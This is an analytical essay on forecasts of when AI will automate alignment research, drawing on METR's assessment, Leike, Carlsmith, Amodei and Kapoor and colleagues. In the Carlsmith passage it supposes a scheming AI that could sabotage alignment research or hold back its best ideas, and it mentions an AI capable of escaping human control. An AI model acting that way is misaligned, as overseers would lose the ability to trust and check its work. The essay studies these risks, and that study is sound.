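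Computing power may limit alignment research less than it limits capabilities research. Carlsmith points out that alignment experiments often need less of it, though this would change if researchers had to retrain models from scratch to learn what makes them deceptive. He worries more about whether companies will provide the time, staff and computing power the work needs.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR's findings as showing no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns so far. Outsiders can't easily check this, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The assessment also concerns the development of more capable models,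 so it might not reveal a bottleneck in judging alignment work.

### How far the results should move a forecast

How much someone should change a forecast depends on how much more likely the evidence is if automation comes early than if it doesn't. As an example with made-up numbers, suppose someone gives a 40% chance to AI doing half of all alignment research by the end of 2028, and the evidence is 1.5 times as likely if that happens as if it doesn't. Multiplying the initial odds of 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, by 1.5 gives odds of 1, or a probability of 50%.

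The mistake to avoid is doing this again for every new result. Let the evidence in the example be fast general progress in AI, which is 90% likely if automation will come early and 60% likely if it won't. Now add a good interpretability result, such as an agent finding a planted flaw. Suppose this is 80% likely when general progress is fast and 20% likely when it is slow, whatever happens with automation later. Taken alone, the result has a probability of

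0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

under early automation and

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56

otherwise, so it looks 1.32 times as likely under early automation. A person who multiplied the odds for general progress and then for three such results would end up at 70%. But anyone who already knows that general progress is fast should expect each result with a probability of 80% in both cases. The results add nothing, and the right answer is still 50%.

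The interpretability and auditing agents mostly ran on models that companies had built for general use, and the same models also wrote code and did better on other benchmarks. When a new model explains circuits better than the last one, a forecaster who has already accounted for its general ability learns very little about automation from the improvement.

The exception is a result that general progress would not have predicted, such as agents that write excellent code but can't tell what their experiments show. If such failures were 0.8 times as likely under early automation as otherwise, seeing them would lower the probability of early automation from 50% to 44%. The most useful interpretability results for forecasting therefore compare an agent's judgement with what its other abilities would predict.

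Agreement among forecasters has the same problem, because three early forecasts published within a week rely heavily on METR's report, a single study of one company. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, published the day after the report, Cotra (2026) argued that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She works at METR but was not involved in the report. She also thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Mowshowitz's forecast followed three days later. Lifland and colleagues published theirs the day after that and named the report as the biggest single reason they changed their minds.

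### Leike's case and the replies to it

Leike gives no date, but in January he described the automated alignment researcher as in sight. *Alignment is not solved* argues that people don't have to align a superintelligence directly if they have a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. Such a model would be roughly human-level, so experts could still understand its work. If human researchers could eventually solve the problem, the model could solve it much sooner.

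He also had evidence that current methods work. In early 2025 he was nervous enough about deceptive models to write an internal memo about them. Over the next months, scores on Anthropic's automated audits improved from Claude Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 and again to Opus 4.5, and he concluded that the memo looked wrong in hindsight. By then Claude was doing most of the transcript reading, and it had been passing the alignment team's research brainstorming interview since Sonnet 3.7.

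The best reason for caution comes from the same essay, which reports that Leike's team spent much of its 2025 research on supervising AI on hard tasks that lack clear criteria and made little progress. He doesn't know why. He proposes to work around the problem by making more of alignment measurable. Where no metric exists, researchers could write a scoring guide, let agents optimize for it, and fix its flaws until it becomes hard to exploit.

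In a reply to *Alignment is not solved*, a reader argues that this won't catch mistakes that all the agents share. Human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes and criticize each other. If most researchers are copies of one model, they will tend to make the same mistakes. Judgement is also spread throughout the work, including decisions about how to structure the code, what to plot and which patterns to mention, so nobody can separate it out and check it alone.

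Correlated errors are a serious problem for Leike's suggestion that models could replicate their most interesting findings many times. Suppose each replication has a 20% chance of wrongly confirming a false result. If the errors are independent, the chance that five replications all confirm it is about 0.03%. If all five always make the same error, the chance is still 20%. Using models from different companies would help, but those models learn from much of the same text. Bowkis and colleagues also worry about correlated errors, even among agents that aren't trying to deceive anyone.

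Not everyone at Anthropic shared Leike's optimism. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned in September with that accusation. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

Carlsmith distinguishes when AI could do top-level alignment research from when people can safely get it to do so. Leike's essay tends to treat these dates as one. Carlsmith expects the ability to arrive in any case, since an AI capable enough to escape human control would probably also be capable of this research. But that AI might be scheming, which means secretly pursuing its own goals, and it could then sabotage the research or hold back its best ideas. People would need stronger checks against such a model than against one that makes honest mistakes. Even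 if an AI passed those checks, people could not step aside, because its safety might still depend on their reviewing its work.

### Interpretability's own deadline

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked whether interpretability would be ready by the time people needed it. He compared the goal to an MRI scan that could reveal a wide range of problems in an advanced model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He said he would bet strongly on reaching it within five to ten years, but he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

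Automation is one of the few ways to close that gap. In 2025 researchers had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions. Suppose his estimate of five to ten years was right, the work continued at its 2025 pace until November 2026, and AI then doubled the pace. The work would finish between the middle of 2028 and early 2031. To finish by the end of 2027, it would have to go about three to eight times as fast as in 2025 from November 2026 on. These inputs are illustrative too, and Amodei may already have counted on some help from AI. Faster AI research would also bring the deadline closer, so interpretability can catch up only if it speeds up more than AI development does.

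Anthropic also had a nearer-term goal of having interpretability "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. That goal looked distant at the end of 2026, after the AuditBench results, in which the best tool didn't use the model's internals.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team would question whether the full scan is necessary, since a partial understanding of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was enough to fix a misleading safety test. If researchers find enough partial tools like this, Amodei's estimate of five to ten years for the full scan matters less. But partial tools work best on problems that people already suspect, and Amodei wants a scan that could find unsuspected problems.

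### The gap between checkable and open-ended work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, offer the main alternative to the early forecasts. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they object that most evidence for this comes from tasks where success is easy to verify. They see a "growing chasm" between these tasks and open-ended ones, and they expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit AI's effects on society.

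METR's estimate does not contradict them, because it applies to well-specified tasks. AI could be improving twice as fast on those tasks while improving slowly on open-ended research. That would help the parts of alignment research that have good metrics, but it would help the rest very little.

Kapoor and colleagues' own evidence is thin, though. Two rejected papers and one repeated project show a gap in the summer of 2026, but to show that the gap is growing, they would need results on similar open-ended questions from at least two generations of models. They plan to repeat the tests regularly with better models and agent software, which should show whether it is.

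### Observations that would change the dates

Few of these people have said exactly what would change their minds, but their arguments and their past revisions make it fairly clear.

| Position | Reasons to expect automation sooner | Reasons to expect it later |
|---|---|---|
| Leike | Agents improve at hard tasks without clear criteria | Trying many ideas and filtering them fails to make up for poor taste, or audit scores get worse as models improve |
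| Carlsmith | People with AI help can judge research outside their expertise | Models sabotage or withhold research, or companies don't invest enough in it |
| Amodei, on interpretability | Tools reliably find flaws that nobody planted | Finding circuits continues to require mostly human work |
| Lifland and colleagues | New measurements show AI speeding up research further | The speed-up levels off, or companies deliberately slow down |
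| Kapoor and colleagues | Experts accept agents' papers on open-ended questions | Better models keep getting clear rejections |

Lifland and colleagues have the best record of revising their dates in public. Their full model gave later dates when they assumed that AI had been speeding up progress by only 1.2 times in May and 1.7 times in November than when they used the November figure alone. New measurements at Anthropic or another company could therefore change their forecast within months. Leike has also changed his mind because of evidence, in his case a set of audit scores. Those scores could keep improving while agents remained poor at open-ended research, so they are better evidence of whether current models are safe than of when automation will arrive.

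The next year of open-ended tests will contradict at least one of two claims, the forecast for 2027 or the growing chasm. If AI can replace a company's best researchers by the end of 2027, expert reviewers should by then be accepting papers that agents write on questions without a score. A fair test would mix these papers with papers by people working on the same questions, without telling the reviewers which came from agents. For alignment research, some of the questions should be about whether a model is safe to use, because no agent in the 2026 experiments had to answer that.
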